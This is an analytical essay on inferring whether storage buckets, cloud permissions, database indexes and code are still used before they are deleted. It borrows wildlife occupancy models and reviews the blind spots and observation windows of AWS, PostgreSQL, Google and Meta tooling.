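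In Maryland, air temperature clearly affected whether volunteers heard spring peepers. The peepers' estimated occupancy was 77 per cent for ponds and lakes and 100 per cent for swamps, marshes and wet meadows. The data couldn't show whether temperature or habitat mattered for the toads, but all four versions of the model put their occupancy at 49 or 50 per cent.

### What the model assumes

A fleet of computing resources can violate all the assumptions of occupancy models listed in *Hierarchical multi-scale occupancy estimation for monitoring wildlife populations* (Pavlacky, White and colleagues, 2012). These are that sites don't change status during the survey, detections are independent, nobody records a species that isn't there, and the model accounts for differences in detection and occupancy.

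A bucket's status can change when a team retires or launches a program. Suppose the log records every read and 50 buckets are in use each week, but 10 buckets fall out of use between the two checks and 10 others come into use. The log then shows 40 buckets with reads in both weeks and 20 with reads in only one. The model treats those 20 as in use both weeks but missed in one, so it estimates that 62 or 63 buckets are in use at a time rather than 50.

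MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, say that the method still works if status changes at random, but "occupancy" then means use at some time during the survey. They add that a few large carnivores may use nearly all of an area over a long period. Similarly, a small team of analysts who move from one scratch bucket to the next could make almost all of them look used over a year.

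Checks made close together are not independent. If every program that reads the buckets runs only in alternate months, two checks in the same month will find each bucket either read twice or not at all. No bucket has a mixed history, so the model estimates the detection probability p as 1 and the amount of missed use as zero, even though the checks missed every bucket whose program was idle that month. Dependence between buckets makes the margins of error too narrow, because forty buckets read by one program provide little more information than one bucket.

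False records of use push the estimates up, and by more than one might expect. Miller et al. (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, note that ecologists had paid much less attention to these errors than to missed detections. Suppose a security scan leaves one stray read in each of 10 unused buckets in the fleet of 100. The numbers of buckets with use recorded in both checks, one check and neither become 18, 34 and 48, and the estimated number in use rises from 50 to 68. Ten of the extra 18 are the scanned buckets themselves. The other eight are added because the stray single reads make the checks look less reliable, so the model estimates more missed use among the buckets with no recorded use.

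A week's log may show no reads of a bucket that is still in use, either because the program that reads it didn't run or because the log didn't capture the reads. Pavlacky and colleagues made a similar distinction when they surveyed birds at up to 16 points in each of 56 one-kilometre squares in the Black Hills. They separated the chance that a species present in a square is near a given point from the chance that an observer there detects it when it is. If the program has a 0.3 chance of running in a given week, and the log has a 0.9 chance of capturing its reads when it does, p is 0.27. Perfect logging would raise p only to 0.3, so the team would do better to check more weeks.

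### Why rarely used buckets disappear

When deciding what to delete, the most important assumption is that the model accounts for differences in detection probability, p, between buckets. A model with a single p estimates it from the buckets where reads were observed. Most of those are busy, so the estimate is too high for quiet buckets.

Suppose 40 buckets each have a 90 per cent chance of showing reads in a given week, and another 40 have a 10 per cent chance. After two weeks, about 33 of these 80 buckets will have shown no reads, nearly all of them from the second group. But the model with a single p estimates that p is 0.82 and that 49 buckets are in use, which implies that fewer than two of the silent buckets are in use.

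Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen (2022), in *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity*, proved that ignoring differences in detection makes the estimated occupancy too low, and worked out roughly by how much. Their main result is for counts, such as the number of reads in the whole window. If buckets in use average μ reads and this expected number varies between buckets with variance σ², then with enough buckets the estimate settles at about the true share multiplied by

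1 / (1 + σ² / (2(e^μ − 1 − μ)))

In the model, an average of one read with a variance of one is enough to detect about 59 per cent of the buckets in use. Raising the average to three without changing the variance increases that share to about 97 per cent. Longer windows therefore help if they raise the average faster than the spread.

Hwang and colleagues also considered models that instead ignore differences in occupancy. The estimated average can still be correct if the sites most likely to be occupied are neither easier nor harder to detect than the rest. The estimate is too high if they are easier to detect and too low if they are harder. This is a reason for a team with limited time to put more effort into modelling how often different buckets are read than which ones are in use.

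Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating abundance from repeated presence–absence data or point counts*, offer one way to allow for differences that nobody has measured. They reasoned that observers are more likely to detect a species where it has more individuals. If each animal has a chance r of being noticed on a visit, and a site has N animals, the chance of noticing at least one is

p = 1 − (1 − r)^N

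The number of animals at each site, N, is unknown, so the model assumes that it follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if animals were scattered at random. If the average is λ animals per site, the share of sites with at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). The model still has only two unknowns, r and λ, but it now allows some occupied sites to be harder to detect than others.

Royle and Nichols tried the model on five bird species along a road in New Hampshire, where one observer had stopped at the same 50 points 11 times within a month. The new model fitted better than the one with a single p for every species. It raised the estimated occupancy from 42 to 49 per cent for the hermit thrush, the hardest species to detect, and lowered the estimate from 90 to 89 per cent for the wood thrush. A more flexible distribution for N worked badly, giving an average of about 30 wood thrushes at each stop,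 which Royle and Nichols considered impossible.

For buckets, N could be the number of programs that use a bucket, and r the chance that each program reads it in a given week. Fitted to the original 100 buckets, the model gives r = 0.47 and λ = 0.75. About 53 buckets are then in use, including 11 of the silent ones, so the chance that a silent bucket is in use rises from 14 to 19 per cent. Both models reproduce the counts of 18, 24 and 58 exactly, so the counts don't distinguish between them.

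### Never used, or used too rarely to see

The same counts also fit a much worse case, in which all 100 buckets are in use, 50 with a weekly detection probability of 0.6 and 50 with a probability of 0.0001. The expected counts are still 18, 24 and 58, to within a small fraction of a bucket, but every bucket with no recorded reads is in use. No analysis of these counts can rule this out, because a bucket that is almost never read leaves the same record as one that is never read.

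Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, showed that the problem also arises in less extreme cases. He took a population in which 75 per cent of sites were occupied and the log-odds of p followed a bell curve, with five visits to each site. He then looked for the closest match under other assumptions about how p varies. The last column below follows from his figures.

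| Assumption about p | Sites occupied | Never detected | Detected once | Detected twice | Chance that a silent site is occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (the truth) | 75% | 63.0% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 60% |
| Beta distribution, another smooth curve | 91% | 63.0% | 22.3% | 9.6% | 86% |
| Two groups of sites | 62% | 63.0% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 40% |
| Royle and Nichols model | 57% | 62.9% | 21.3% | 11.1% | 32% |
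| Same p everywhere | 51% | 63.0% | 20.5% | 12.2% | 22% |

The models in the first three rows predict almost identical data. With 200 sites, a statistical test would reject the beta or two-group model only about 5 per cent of the time, which is also how often it would reject the true model. Royle found that increasing the number of visits to 10 or 20 usually helped only a little. Raising the average detection probability helped more, because the competing models then gave similar estimates of occupancy, even though the data still couldn't distinguish between them.

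Real surveys have the same problem. Observers detected tree swallows at 58 per cent of the stops on one route, and Royle's five models estimated occupancy at 59 to 92 per cent. The four models that let p vary all fitted far better than the one that didn't, but their estimates still ranged from 64 to 92 per cent. The blue jay data showed no sign that p varied, and the simplest model was good enough. Royle concluded that surveyors should deal with low or uneven detection when they design a survey, because more elaborate models can't correct for it afterwards.

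Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, questioned whether adjusting for missed detections is worthwhile. They fitted the model to surveys of two small Australian birds in woodland patches, with two visits per patch, and for one species the estimated occupancy swung between zero and one. In simulations where detection depended on the number of birds, the model's bias was about as large as the bias from ignoring missed detections. They argued that nobody can tell how large the bias is in a real survey, because nobody can observe the true number of birds.

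Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, replied that this result came from an extreme scenario. In one group of sites, the species was nearly undetectable at more than a fifth of the occupied sites, while at another fifth a single visit was more likely than not to find it. With less severe differences, the occupancy model clearly did better than a simple count of the sites with detections. They accepted that the model's estimates can be very imprecise. In one scenario with 55 sites and two visits, its mean squared error was 2.8 times that of the simple count, though with 165 sites it was slightly lower than the count's. They argued that the model's wide margins reflect real uncertainty, which the simple count does not show, even though it can be the same whether 40 or 80 per cent of sites are occupied.

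The defenders are right that ignoring missed use is worse, because it means assuming that all 58 buckets with no observed use are unused. But the scenario they called unusual for birds is probably common for storage buckets. A website may read one bucket every second while an accountant opens another once a year. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues themselves say that reliable inference needs a non-negligible chance of detection wherever the species is present, and a two-week check doesn't provide that for the accountant's bucket.

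The simple model is still useful as a rough lower limit, because ignoring differences in p makes it underestimate missed use if its other assumptions hold. In the original example, the true chance that a bucket with no observed use is still in use is therefore probably above 14 per cent. A team that considers 14 per cent too risky can keep the buckets without refining the model, but an estimate of 1 per cent wouldn't show that deletion is safe, since the true chance could be higher.

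Newer methods haven't removed the difficulty. *Evaluating multi-season occupancy models with autocorrelation fitted to heterogeneous datasets* (2025) tested a model that uses information from nearby places and times. The model handled uneven numbers of visits well, but large gaps in the data pulled the estimates for individual sites towards an average that was too high. *Bayesian inference on beta diversity via feature allocation models* (2026) describes a model in which one parameter shifts probability between absence and missed detection without changing the fit to the data. The paper therefore reports how its conclusions change as that parameter varies, instead of estimating it. A team could likewise state the chance that a bucket with no observed use is in use under several assumptions about the users least likely to be observed.

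### From ponds to software

Nobody appears to have published an occupancy model of which buckets, servers or permissions are in use. The case for using one to guide deletions therefore rests on analogy, without a record of success in practice.

The most closely related models are those of undiscovered software bugs. *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (Dey and Chakraborty, 2022) defines a bug's size as the number of inputs that would pass through it over the software's lifetime. Its formula for the chance of detecting a bug is the Royle and Nichols formula with the bug's size in place of the number of animals. The paper applies the model to test data from a commercial program and from space mission software. *Size biased Multinomial Modelling of detection data in Software testing* (Ghosh, Chakraborty and Dey, 2024) applies a related model to flight control software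 from the Indian Space Research Organisation, where bugs on rarely run paths are also the hardest to find.

These models support the idea that software has an equivalent of the hard-to-detect animal, but they serve a different purpose. The researchers want to know how many bugs remain and how much trouble they will cause. A bug that few inputs reach will seldom cause a failure, so they can judge reliability by the total size of the remaining bugs and worry less about the small ones. But a rarely read bucket may still be important, because the one file that an accountant opens each year may be the company's tax record.

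A company could test whether the model transfers to its own fleet. The simple model predicts that about 8 of the 58 silent buckets, or 14 per cent, are in use. Engineers could pick 20 of the 58 at random and trace their users by other means, and they should find about three in use. If they find ten, the quiet users access their buckets much less often than the model assumed, and the company should replace the 14 per cent with the share it found.

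## What usage records fail to show

People miss a real use of a resource for two reasons. The first is that the use falls outside the window they watch, as with a program that reads its bucket once a year, and watching for longer solves that problem. The second is that the use happens during the window but falls in a *blind spot*, a kind of use that the record cannot show however long anyone watches. If the company logs only reads, its log won't include the program that writes a report into the bucket every night and crashes when the bucket is missing.

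Occupancy models can't find blind spots, because no check ever succeeds on a bucket whose only use falls in one.

### The floor under the calculation

Let u be the share of needed resources that never show use in the record. Let m be the chance that any other needed resource shows no use during the window. The miss probability for needed resources as a whole is then u + (1 − u) × m, and Bayes' formula becomes

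remaining probability = prior × (u + (1 − u)m) / (prior × (u + (1 − u)m) + 1 − prior)

A longer window shrinks m towards zero but leaves u where it was, so the remaining probability of need never falls below

floor = prior × u / (prior × u + 1 − prior)

With a prior of 0.5 and u = 0.05, the floor is 4.8 per cent. Suppose people use the other needed buckets at random times, on average once every 30 days. After 90 days without recorded use, the probability that a bucket is needed is 8.9 per cent. After 180 days it is 5.0 per cent, and after a year 4.8 per cent. An engineer who forgot about the blind spot would calculate 0.25 per cent after 180 days, about a twentieth of the true figure.

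| Share of needed resources the record can't show | Floor, prior 10% | Floor, prior 50% | Floor, prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 31% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 17% | 64% |

However long a record shows no use, it can multiply the odds that a resource is needed by no less than u, the share of needed resources that the record misses. When u is 0.05, the odds fall by at most a factor of 20. A team that starts with a 50 per cent probability of need and wants to get below 1 per cent needs a record that misses no more than about one needed resource in 100. If the team starts at 90 per cent, the record can miss no more than about one in 900, and few usage records are likely to be that complete.

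The team can't estimate u from the record. It can check how many of the needed buckets in its last clean-up had users that never appeared in the log. It can also read the record's documentation, which often lists what the record leaves out.

### Permissions on Amazon's cloud

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes unusually detailed documentation for its "last accessed" information, which helps customers find and remove unused permissions. Service-level information gives the date an account last tried to reach a service, such as file storage, and action-level information gives the date it last tried a particular action, such as creating a bucket.

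The action-level information covers only management actions, which include creating, changing and deleting resources. It leaves out all "data plane" events, such as opening a file in a bucket. A payroll program could therefore read files from a bucket every minute, and its permission to read them would never show as used at this level. The service-level date would keep changing, but it wouldn't show which bucket the program was reading.

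Amazon also doesn't track PassRole, a permission that lets someone hand a set of access rights to an Amazon service, for example so that a new server can read a bucket. An administrator who removed PassRole from every account with no recorded use of it would remove it from everyone who relies on it. Here u is 1, so the formula leaves the prior unchanged.

Amazon's report covers access that an account has through its own policies or those of its groups. A third omission is access through resource-based policies, which a bucket's owner can attach to the bucket itself, perhaps to let in a supplier's account. The report also leaves out anonymous requests. A team that wants to know whether outsiders use a bucket needs a different record.

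The tracking start dates limit only how far back the records go. Amazon began tracking management actions for storage in April 2020, for virtual servers in April 2021 and for most other services in May 2023. Tracking started later in some regions, such as Tel Aviv in August 2023. Every region on Amazon's list now has more than three years of action-level data, so the start dates matter mainly for very rare uses. Service-level information may go back only 400 days, and regions that aren't on the list have no data.

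An action may be missing from the report because the account lacks permission for it or because Amazon does not track it yet. A team should check Amazon's list of tracked actions before concluding that Amazon looked for the action's use and found none.

### Index counters in PostgreSQL

Like the index of a book, a database index lets the database find rows without reading the whole table. Indexes take up disk space and slow down writing, so administrators like to delete unused ones. PostgreSQL, a widely used free database program, records how many times it has searched each index in a counter called idx_scan. A zero can mean that the index has never been used, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

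A usage counter may have been reset to zero recently. According to PostgreSQL's *The Cumulative Statistics System*, administrators can reset the counters for a whole database or for one index. The counters also reset after a crash, an immediate shutdown or a recovery from a backup, but not after an ordinary server restart. An administrator who looks for unused indexes on the Monday after a weekend crash may find that almost every index has a count of zero.

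The guide *How to find unused indexes* therefore recommends first checking when the database's statistics were last reset. Until recently, the tables of counters didn't show when a single index's counters were last reset. A change Paquier announced in *pgsql* (2025), a list of changes to PostgreSQL, added that date. It is part of version 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) released in November 2026.

The searches may also have happened on another server. Many companies keep a replica, a second server that copies every change from the main one, and send it their reporting queries to reduce the load on the main server. Crunchy Data's *Hot Standby*, a copy of the official manual, explains that a replica records its own index use. Those counts aren't copied back, so an index that speeds up a hundred reports a day can have a count of zero on the main server. Administrators can't add or remove indexes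 on the replica alone, because it copies them from the main server, so deleting the index there removes it from the replica too.

Finally, the counter misses some of the work that indexes do. A unique index stops two rows from having the same value, such as the same account number. Crawford (2010), in *Understanding pg_stat_user_indexes*, reported tables with up to millions of rows whose primary-key index, which keeps each row's identifier unique, had a count of zero. In the same discussion, Josh Kupershmidt gave a short, repeatable test that creates a table with two unique columns and inserts 100,000 rows. PostgreSQL has to check every row for duplicates, yet the counters for both indexes stay at zero.

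*Get rid of your unused indexes*, by the database consultancy CYBERTEC, describes another use that the counter does not record. When someone indexes a calculated value, such as a name in lower case, PostgreSQL gathers statistics about that value. Those statistics help it choose faster ways to run queries, including queries that never search the index. CYBERTEC's search for unused indexes therefore excludes both unique indexes and indexes on calculated values.

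That is the right way to treat a known blind spot, since a zero for such an index is no evidence either way. The harm from a wrong deletion may also be hard to notice. PostgreSQL refuses to drop an index that supports a declared constraint, but someone can create a unique index without declaring a constraint. If an administrator drops that index, the database starts accepting duplicates without warning.

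CYBERTEC's author overstated the case in telling one reader that the remaining indexes on its list were "guaranteed to be useless". Another reader replied that the list included indexes without which some of their company's regular queries would take hours. The author suspected a simple mistake, such as looking at a test database, but the reader insisted that nobody had reset the statistics. A crash could still have reset them, or a replica could have handled the queries, but the exchange doesn't show what happened.

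### Needs that produce no use

Better logging could fill many of the gaps in Amazon's and PostgreSQL's records, but it can't show that people need the resources they keep in reserve, like the spare key on the neighbour's hook.

| Resource | Why someone needs it | Where the need might show |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copy | To restore files after losing the originals | Backup schedule, regular writes to the copy |
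| Failover server | To take over when the main server fails | Replication settings, recovery plan |
| Records under legal retention | A law, contract or court order requires the company to keep them | Retention schedule, the legal department |
| Emergency credentials | To get into a system when the normal login fails | Incident plan, a sealed envelope in the safe |
| Example code | To show engineers how to call a library | Links from the documentation |

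Meta runs a system that automatically deletes unused data and relies on backups as a final safeguard in case that system deletes something by mistake. A search for unread files would list those backups as candidates for deletion.

A failover server can be busy while its counters stay at zero. PostgreSQL replicas don't add to their table and index counters when they copy changes from the main server, so if a company keeps a replica only as a spare and never queries it, those counters don't reflect the work it is doing.

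In the formula, these needs count towards u, as do uses that the log misses. A company can make some of these needs visible by holding drills. If it restores files from every backup once a quarter, each backup will have some reads in most 90-day windows, and one with no reads is worth investigating. Drills don't reveal the need to keep records under legal retention, because that duty doesn't depend on anyone opening them.

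### Activity that is not need

The opposite error is to treat activity such as a nightly virus scan as evidence that something is needed. This does less harm than a wrong deletion, since the company only keeps paying for something it could have removed. But if this error is common, usage records are almost worthless for deciding what to delete.

Suppose half the buckets are needed, and a needed bucket has a 95 per cent chance of showing real use in 90 days. A backup program also reads 90 per cent of all buckets, chosen without regard to need. The log then shows reads for 99.5 per cent of needed buckets and 90 per cent of unneeded ones, so finding reads for a bucket raises the probability that it is needed from 50 to only 52.5 per cent. Without the backup program, finding reads would have established that the bucket was needed.

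When Meta judges whether anyone uses a type of data, it counts reads from sources such as the servers that run its websites and ignores reads by its backup systems.

Refused requests are harder to interpret. Amazon's service-level information includes every attempt to reach a service, even those Amazon denied. An abandoned program that lost its access long ago could keep a permission looking active by trying again every night. But a refused request may also come from a program that still needs access, which an administrator removed by mistake. Amazon advises customers to check CloudTrail, its detailed log of requests, to see which attempts succeeded.

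PostgreSQL's index counter can also overstate how much an index is used. A single query that looks for several values can add several searches to the count, and so can an engineer who runs a query just to see how PostgreSQL carries it out. CYBERTEC therefore suggests treating indexes with fewer than ten searches as candidates for deletion. This is reasonable for most ordinary indexes, because a mistake usually means only a slow query until someone rebuilds the index. The same rule would be reckless for buckets, because a single read might be the annual audit.

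Filtering out activity can also remove evidence of real use. If the account that copies a company's buckets every night also restores them after an outage, ignoring that account hides the restorations. If the record contains enough detail, a team should therefore filter by what the program was doing as well as by account.

### How Google traces a sign of life

Google faces the problem of false activity on a large scale, because its automated tests keep running code that nobody otherwise uses. The company keeps billions of lines of code in one shared repository. Norman, a Google engineer, describes Sensenmann, the company's system for deleting dead code. As of 2023, Sensenmann was proposing more than 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5 per cent of Google's C++ code.

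When a program runs in a Google data centre or on an employee's computer, Google logs the time and the program's identity. These logs can't show directly whether anyone needs a library, because a library is shared code that other programs include and doesn't run on its own. To check whether libraries are needed, Sensenmann uses a dependency graph, a map of which programs, libraries and tests depend on which others. Google already has this map because its build system uses it to assemble programs.

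Sensenmann first marks every program in active use as alive, then marks everything those programs depend on, directly or indirectly. Anything left unmarked is a candidate for deletion.

In Norman's example, two programs each have their own library and share a third. One program is in active use, while the other last ran more than a year ago. The active program's use counts as evidence that its own library and the shared one are also in use. There is no such evidence for the idle program or its library, so Sensenmann proposes deleting them together.

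Tests complicate this because Google's testing system runs them automatically. If test runs counted as use, Sensenmann would never delete a library that has a test, so Google ignores them. Google also wants each test deleted along with the library it checks, so Sensenmann treats the two as depending on each other. If a running program needs the library, Sensenmann keeps both. Otherwise, both become candidates for deletion.

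It can be hard to tell which library a test is checking. One test might check a pair of libraries that compress and decompress files. Another might check a web server library and use a library that encodes web addresses only as a helper. The compression test should be kept or deleted along with both its libraries, but the web test should be kept or deleted along with the web server library alone. The graph looks the same in both cases. Sensenmann usually picks the library whose name is closest to the test's name, and Google encourages engineers to mark libraries that exist only to help with tests.

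Google still can't collect logs from some places where programs run, so a program in use there can look dead. In the graph, every library that only that program uses then looks dead too. Google keeps a list of code that Sensenmann must leave alone, including such programs and example code, but somebody has to recognise an exception before it can be listed.

The remaining risk is easier to accept because engineers also review Sensenmann's proposals and Google can restore deleted code from the repository's history. The owner of a storage bucket may have neither safeguard, so an equally large gap in usage records makes deleting the bucket riskier than deleting code.

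### References in code and runs in production

A line of code that names a bucket shows that a program could use it, while a log entry shows that something did. Either can exist without the other. Meta collects both kinds of evidence for its deletion system, SCARF, and its engineers have published examples of how each can mislead.

Code can refer to something that nobody needs. SCARF won't automatically delete a type of data if a debugging script reads it, even if nobody runs the script any more. Meta accepts this caution and relies on a separate part of SCARF to remove dead scripts first. In another of Meta's examples, a program checks whether an object belongs to a class called PhotoRenderer, but no code creates such an object. The check can never succeed, so the reference is no reason to keep the class.

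Two abandoned pieces of code that call each other can also both look needed when each is checked separately. Meta used to check code this way, and it removed nearly 50 per cent more dead code from one of its largest codebases after it began analysing the whole graph of references. Sensenmann avoids this error by treating code as needed only if a chain of references leads to it from a program in use.

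Programs can also use something without code analysis detecting it. Some programs build the name of a file or function while they run, so the full name never appears in the code. Meta reports that misunderstood references of this kind have sometimes led SCARF to delete code still in use, and that some of those deletions reached production. Runtime logs can reveal such uses, as well as uses by programs and files the company can't search, such as a customer's program or a spreadsheet on an accountant's laptop.

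A reference to the bucket in code can be found at any time. A tax program that runs every January contains the bucket's name all year, so searching the code can find a user that a 90-day log would miss. If engineers find the name there and the company still uses the program, the empty log is no reason to doubt that the bucket is needed. If they find nothing, they have ruled out only users whose code is available to search and spells out the name. A later section uses the overlap between code searches and logs to estimate how many users both have missed.

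## Periodic use and how long to watch

A tax program that runs every January does not appear in the access log for most of the year, even if the log captures every read. Many other programs run monthly, like payroll, or quarterly, like a sales report. The chance of missing one depends on how long the team watches compared with the gap between runs.

### The miss probability for scheduled use

Suppose a program reads the bucket once every T days, and a team watches for W days, starting at a random point in the program's cycle. The next read is equally likely to come at any moment in the next T days. The team sees it if it comes in the first W of them, which has probability W/T. The miss probability is therefore

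1 − W/T if W is shorter than T, and zero otherwise

A 90-day window misses a yearly job with probability 1 − 90/365, or about 75 per cent. If only that job reads a bucket, a tool that flags every bucket with no reads in the past 90 days would flag it for about 275 days of every year.

For a 90-day window, this is close to the 78 per cent for reads that come at random times, once a year on average. The two cases diverge as the team keeps watching. Reducing the miss probability to 5 per cent takes three years if the reads come at random, but 347 days if they come on a fixed date. After a full year without a read, the team can rule out the yearly job. Stopping early gives up much of that benefit. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a yearly job needs the bucket, six months without a read lowers that only to about a third.

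Users will read a company's buckets on different cycles. Suppose 60 per cent of needed buckets are read at least weekly, 20 per cent monthly, 10 per cent quarterly and 10 per cent yearly. A 14-day window will miss the use of 29 per cent of them, a 30-day window 16 per cent and a 90-day window 8 per cent. Extending the window to 180 days lowers that only to 5 per cent, because the buckets still missed after 90 days are all read yearly.

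The formula assumes that the window starts at a random point in the cycle, but clean-ups often happen at the same time each year. A team that reviews its buckets every October, using the log for July to September, will miss the January tax program every time. If it reviewed them every February instead, the same 90 days of log would include the program's run.

Periodic jobs can also run late. If an accountant runs the tax program on 10 January one year and 20 February the next, 406 days pass between runs, and a 365-day window can contain no runs for several weeks even though the job is yearly. A quarter is usually 91 or 92 days, slightly longer than the common 90-day window. A team should therefore set W to the longest gap it considers plausible, plus a few days. The dates of past reads can help it estimate that gap, as the next section explains.

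### Ninety looks in one season

When use is seasonal, a log of 90 consecutive days can be much weaker evidence of disuse than a log of 90 days chosen independently at random. Suppose the tax program reads the bucket on about half the days from January to March and never at other times, which averages to about one day in eight over the year. A log of 90 consecutive days, starting at a random point in the year, has about a 51 per cent chance of containing no reads, because about half of all such windows fall entirely outside the season. With 90 days chosen independently from the whole year, the chance would be about six in a million.

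The team could instead check one day in four throughout the year, which is about the same number of days. About 22 of them would fall in the season, so the chance of missing the program would be roughly one in four million. However, this takes a year. It also doesn't help with a job that reads the bucket on only one day a year, since 91 checked days have a 25 per cent chance of including that day no matter how the team arranges them.

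### Checks with the same rhythm as the job

Evenly spaced checks can miss periodic use if each one is a snapshot, such as a list of the programs connected to a database at that moment. An engineer who looks at the list every Monday at 9 a.m. will never see a backup that runs on Sunday nights, even after ten years. Signal-processing engineers call this aliasing. A log that records every read avoids it.

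If a job runs every T days and the engineer checks every C days, the number of different days in the job's cycle that the checks cover is T divided by the largest whole number that divides both T and C. For a payroll job that runs every 28 days, weekly checks cover only 4 of the 28 days, because 7 divides both 7 and 28. The engineer then has an 86 per cent chance of never seeing the job. Checks every nine days cover all 28 days, because 9 and 28 have no common factor above one, so they are certain to catch the job within 252 days.

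Checking on random days also works, but it takes 83 checks to get the chance of missing the payroll job below 5 per cent, whereas 28 checks at nine-day intervals are certain to catch it. Random checks have no fixed interval that could match a job's cycle, though, so the engineer doesn't need to know anything about the job's schedule.

Reading reports on a fixed schedule can create the same problem. If an administrator opens a seven-day usage report on the 20th of every month, the report never covers the payroll run at the end of the month.

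### The windows that tools use

Azure Advisor, a Microsoft service that recommends which rented servers to shut down, looks at the last seven days of use by default. Egg (2021), in *Azure Advisor 'Shutdown or resize your virtual machine' Cost recommendation*, asked on a Microsoft forum how to extend this to a month, because a week was too short to judge a server that runs payroll monthly. Users can now choose 14, 21, 30, 60 or 90 days instead.

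A longer setting may not solve the payroll problem, however. Microsoft's *Optimize virtual machine (VM) or virtual machine scale set (VMSS) spend* describes the servers that Advisor selects as ones that "weren't used at all", but the detailed rules are looser, and one test of processor activity ignores the busiest 5 per cent of the readings. In a week that is more than eight hours, so a four-hour payroll run would not prevent a shutdown recommendation under that test. If the 5 per cent applies to the whole window, a 30-day setting ignores the busiest 36 hours. The run could still prevent the recommendation if it happened in the last three days, which have a stricter test, or if it sent enough data over the network.

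Google Cloud looks back 14 days by default when it identifies idle servers, and customers can shorten that period but not lengthen it. It starts making recommendations for a new server after one day. Google Cloud's *Configure idle VM recommendations* acknowledges that the tool can misclassify servers with intentionally small workloads. For reserved server capacity, Google Cloud looks back seven days by default. *Viewing and applying idle resources recommendations* says that a resource that isn't attached to anything counts as idle after 15 days.

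Most tools that look for unused permissions wait longer. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* gives a fixed window of 90 days for roles, passwords, access keys and individual permissions. AWS re-evaluates the findings every 24 hours and closes one automatically if the access is used again. AWS says its Access Analyzer also defaults to 90 days, but customers can choose any period from 1 to 365 days. The analyzer evaluates only permissions that have existed for the whole period, so it doesn't flag a week-old permission when the period is 90 days. Huawei Cloud's *Creating an Unused Access Analyzer* describes a much shorter limit of seven days for tracking unused permissions, which applies even if the customer sets a longer period.

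Microsoft's Azure SQL database service has an option that automatically drops indexes unused for 90 days. The option is off by default, never drops unique indexes, and never drops unused indexes on the two more expensive service tiers. The service reverses changes that make queries slower, but it checks for at most 72 hours. It could therefore drop an index that speeds up only an annual report and stop checking before the report next runs.

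The table shows how often each window would miss scheduled use, assuming the tool counts any use within the window. Every window is long enough to catch a weekly job that runs on time.

| Tool and what it judges | Window | Misses monthly use | Misses quarterly use | Misses yearly use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Advisor, idle servers (default) | 7 days | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| Azure Advisor, idle servers (longest setting) | 90 days | 0% | 1% | 75% |
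| Google, idle reservations (default) | 7 days | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| Google, idle servers (default and longest setting) | 14 days | 54% | 85% | 96% |
| Google, unattached resources | 15 days | 51% | 84% | 96% |
| Huawei, unused permissions | 7 days at most | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| Azure SQL, unused indexes | 90 days | 0% | 1% | 75% |
| Security Hub, unused access | 90 days | 0% | 1% | 75% |
| Access Analyzer, unused access (default) | 90 days | 0% | 1% | 75% |
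| Access Analyzer, unused access (longest setting) | 365 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon's last-accessed data for services | At least 400 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A short observation window is easier to defend when removal can be reversed or when keeping the resource is risky. Google suggests stopping an idle server, which its owner can start again. An administrator can usually restore a permission in minutes, and leaving an unused one in place gives an intruder more to exploit. Neither reason applies to deleting a bucket that holds the only copy of some files, so a team shouldn't use a permission tool's 90-day window to decide whether to delete one.

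People also use a shorter window than their data allow. In the worked example in AWS's *Identify unused IAM roles and remove them confidently*, an administrator deletes three roles that have been inactive for 90 days, although the same screen covers the past 400. One of them had no activity in all 400 days, which is much better evidence that it was unneeded. In a later example, an administrator removes permissions when Amazon has tracked their use for only 12 days, a window that misses monthly use about 60 per cent of the time. AWS notes there that decisions about less frequent uses must wait for a longer record.

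Sometimes the older records no longer exist. AWS notes that customers can search CloudTrail's event history for only the past 90 days, so a team that wants to see a full year has to start saving those events before it needs them.

Asking people may make up for a short usage record. *Unused Indexes*, from the database consultancy Brent Ozar Unlimited, suggests that an index with no recorded use may just not have been used yet. It tells administrators to ask about monthly, quarterly and annual reports before dropping one. Amazon's tools let customers hide findings for access that they expect to go unused, and AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer simplifies inspection of unused access in your organization* gives the example of a role that staff use only for disaster recovery.

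Some cycles of use are longer than any practical observation period. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) considers a feature that a company launches for a large event held every few years. It argues that building a new version for the next event is usually better than maintaining unused code in between. That makes sense for code that engineers can rewrite, but the company can't recreate records once they are lost.

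### When the failure comes months later

Well-documented outages caused by deleting something used monthly, quarterly or yearly are hard to find. One reason may be that months can pass between the deletion and the failure, so people may not connect the two.

In a hypothetical case, a team finds in October that nobody has read a storage bucket for 90 days, and deletes it. Nothing fails in November or December. The team takes this as a sign that its 90-day rule is safe and deletes 200 more buckets. On 15 January, the program that prepares the company's tax return tries to read last year's figures from the first bucket and fails. By then, the cloud provider has erased its recoverable copies of all the deleted buckets.

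The team's 90-day window was too short to show a yearly read, and its two and a half months without complaints were also too short to show a yearly failure. A company that relies on its record of safe deletions should count only deletions made at least a full cycle ago. The same reasoning helps to decide how long a trial shutdown must last, which a later section covers.

### Many short looks or a few long ones

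Looking for use can take a lot of work when it involves interviewing staff or searching a very large log. Moore and colleagues showed that several short visits work better than one long one when detection varies unpredictably. They also worked out how many visits to make when each has a fixed overhead, such as the drive to the site.

In one example, searchers have ten hours to look for the cascade tree frog at one stream, including an hour of travel for each visit. If one frog lived there, they would detect it 0.67 times per hour on average, but the standard deviation of that rate was two and a half times the average. The best plan was to make three visits and search for 2 hours 20 minutes on each, which gave an 83 per cent chance of finding the frog. If the rate had been constant, a single nine-hour search would have had a 99.8 per cent chance. With three frogs, the best plan was four visits,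 which had a 97 per cent chance of success.

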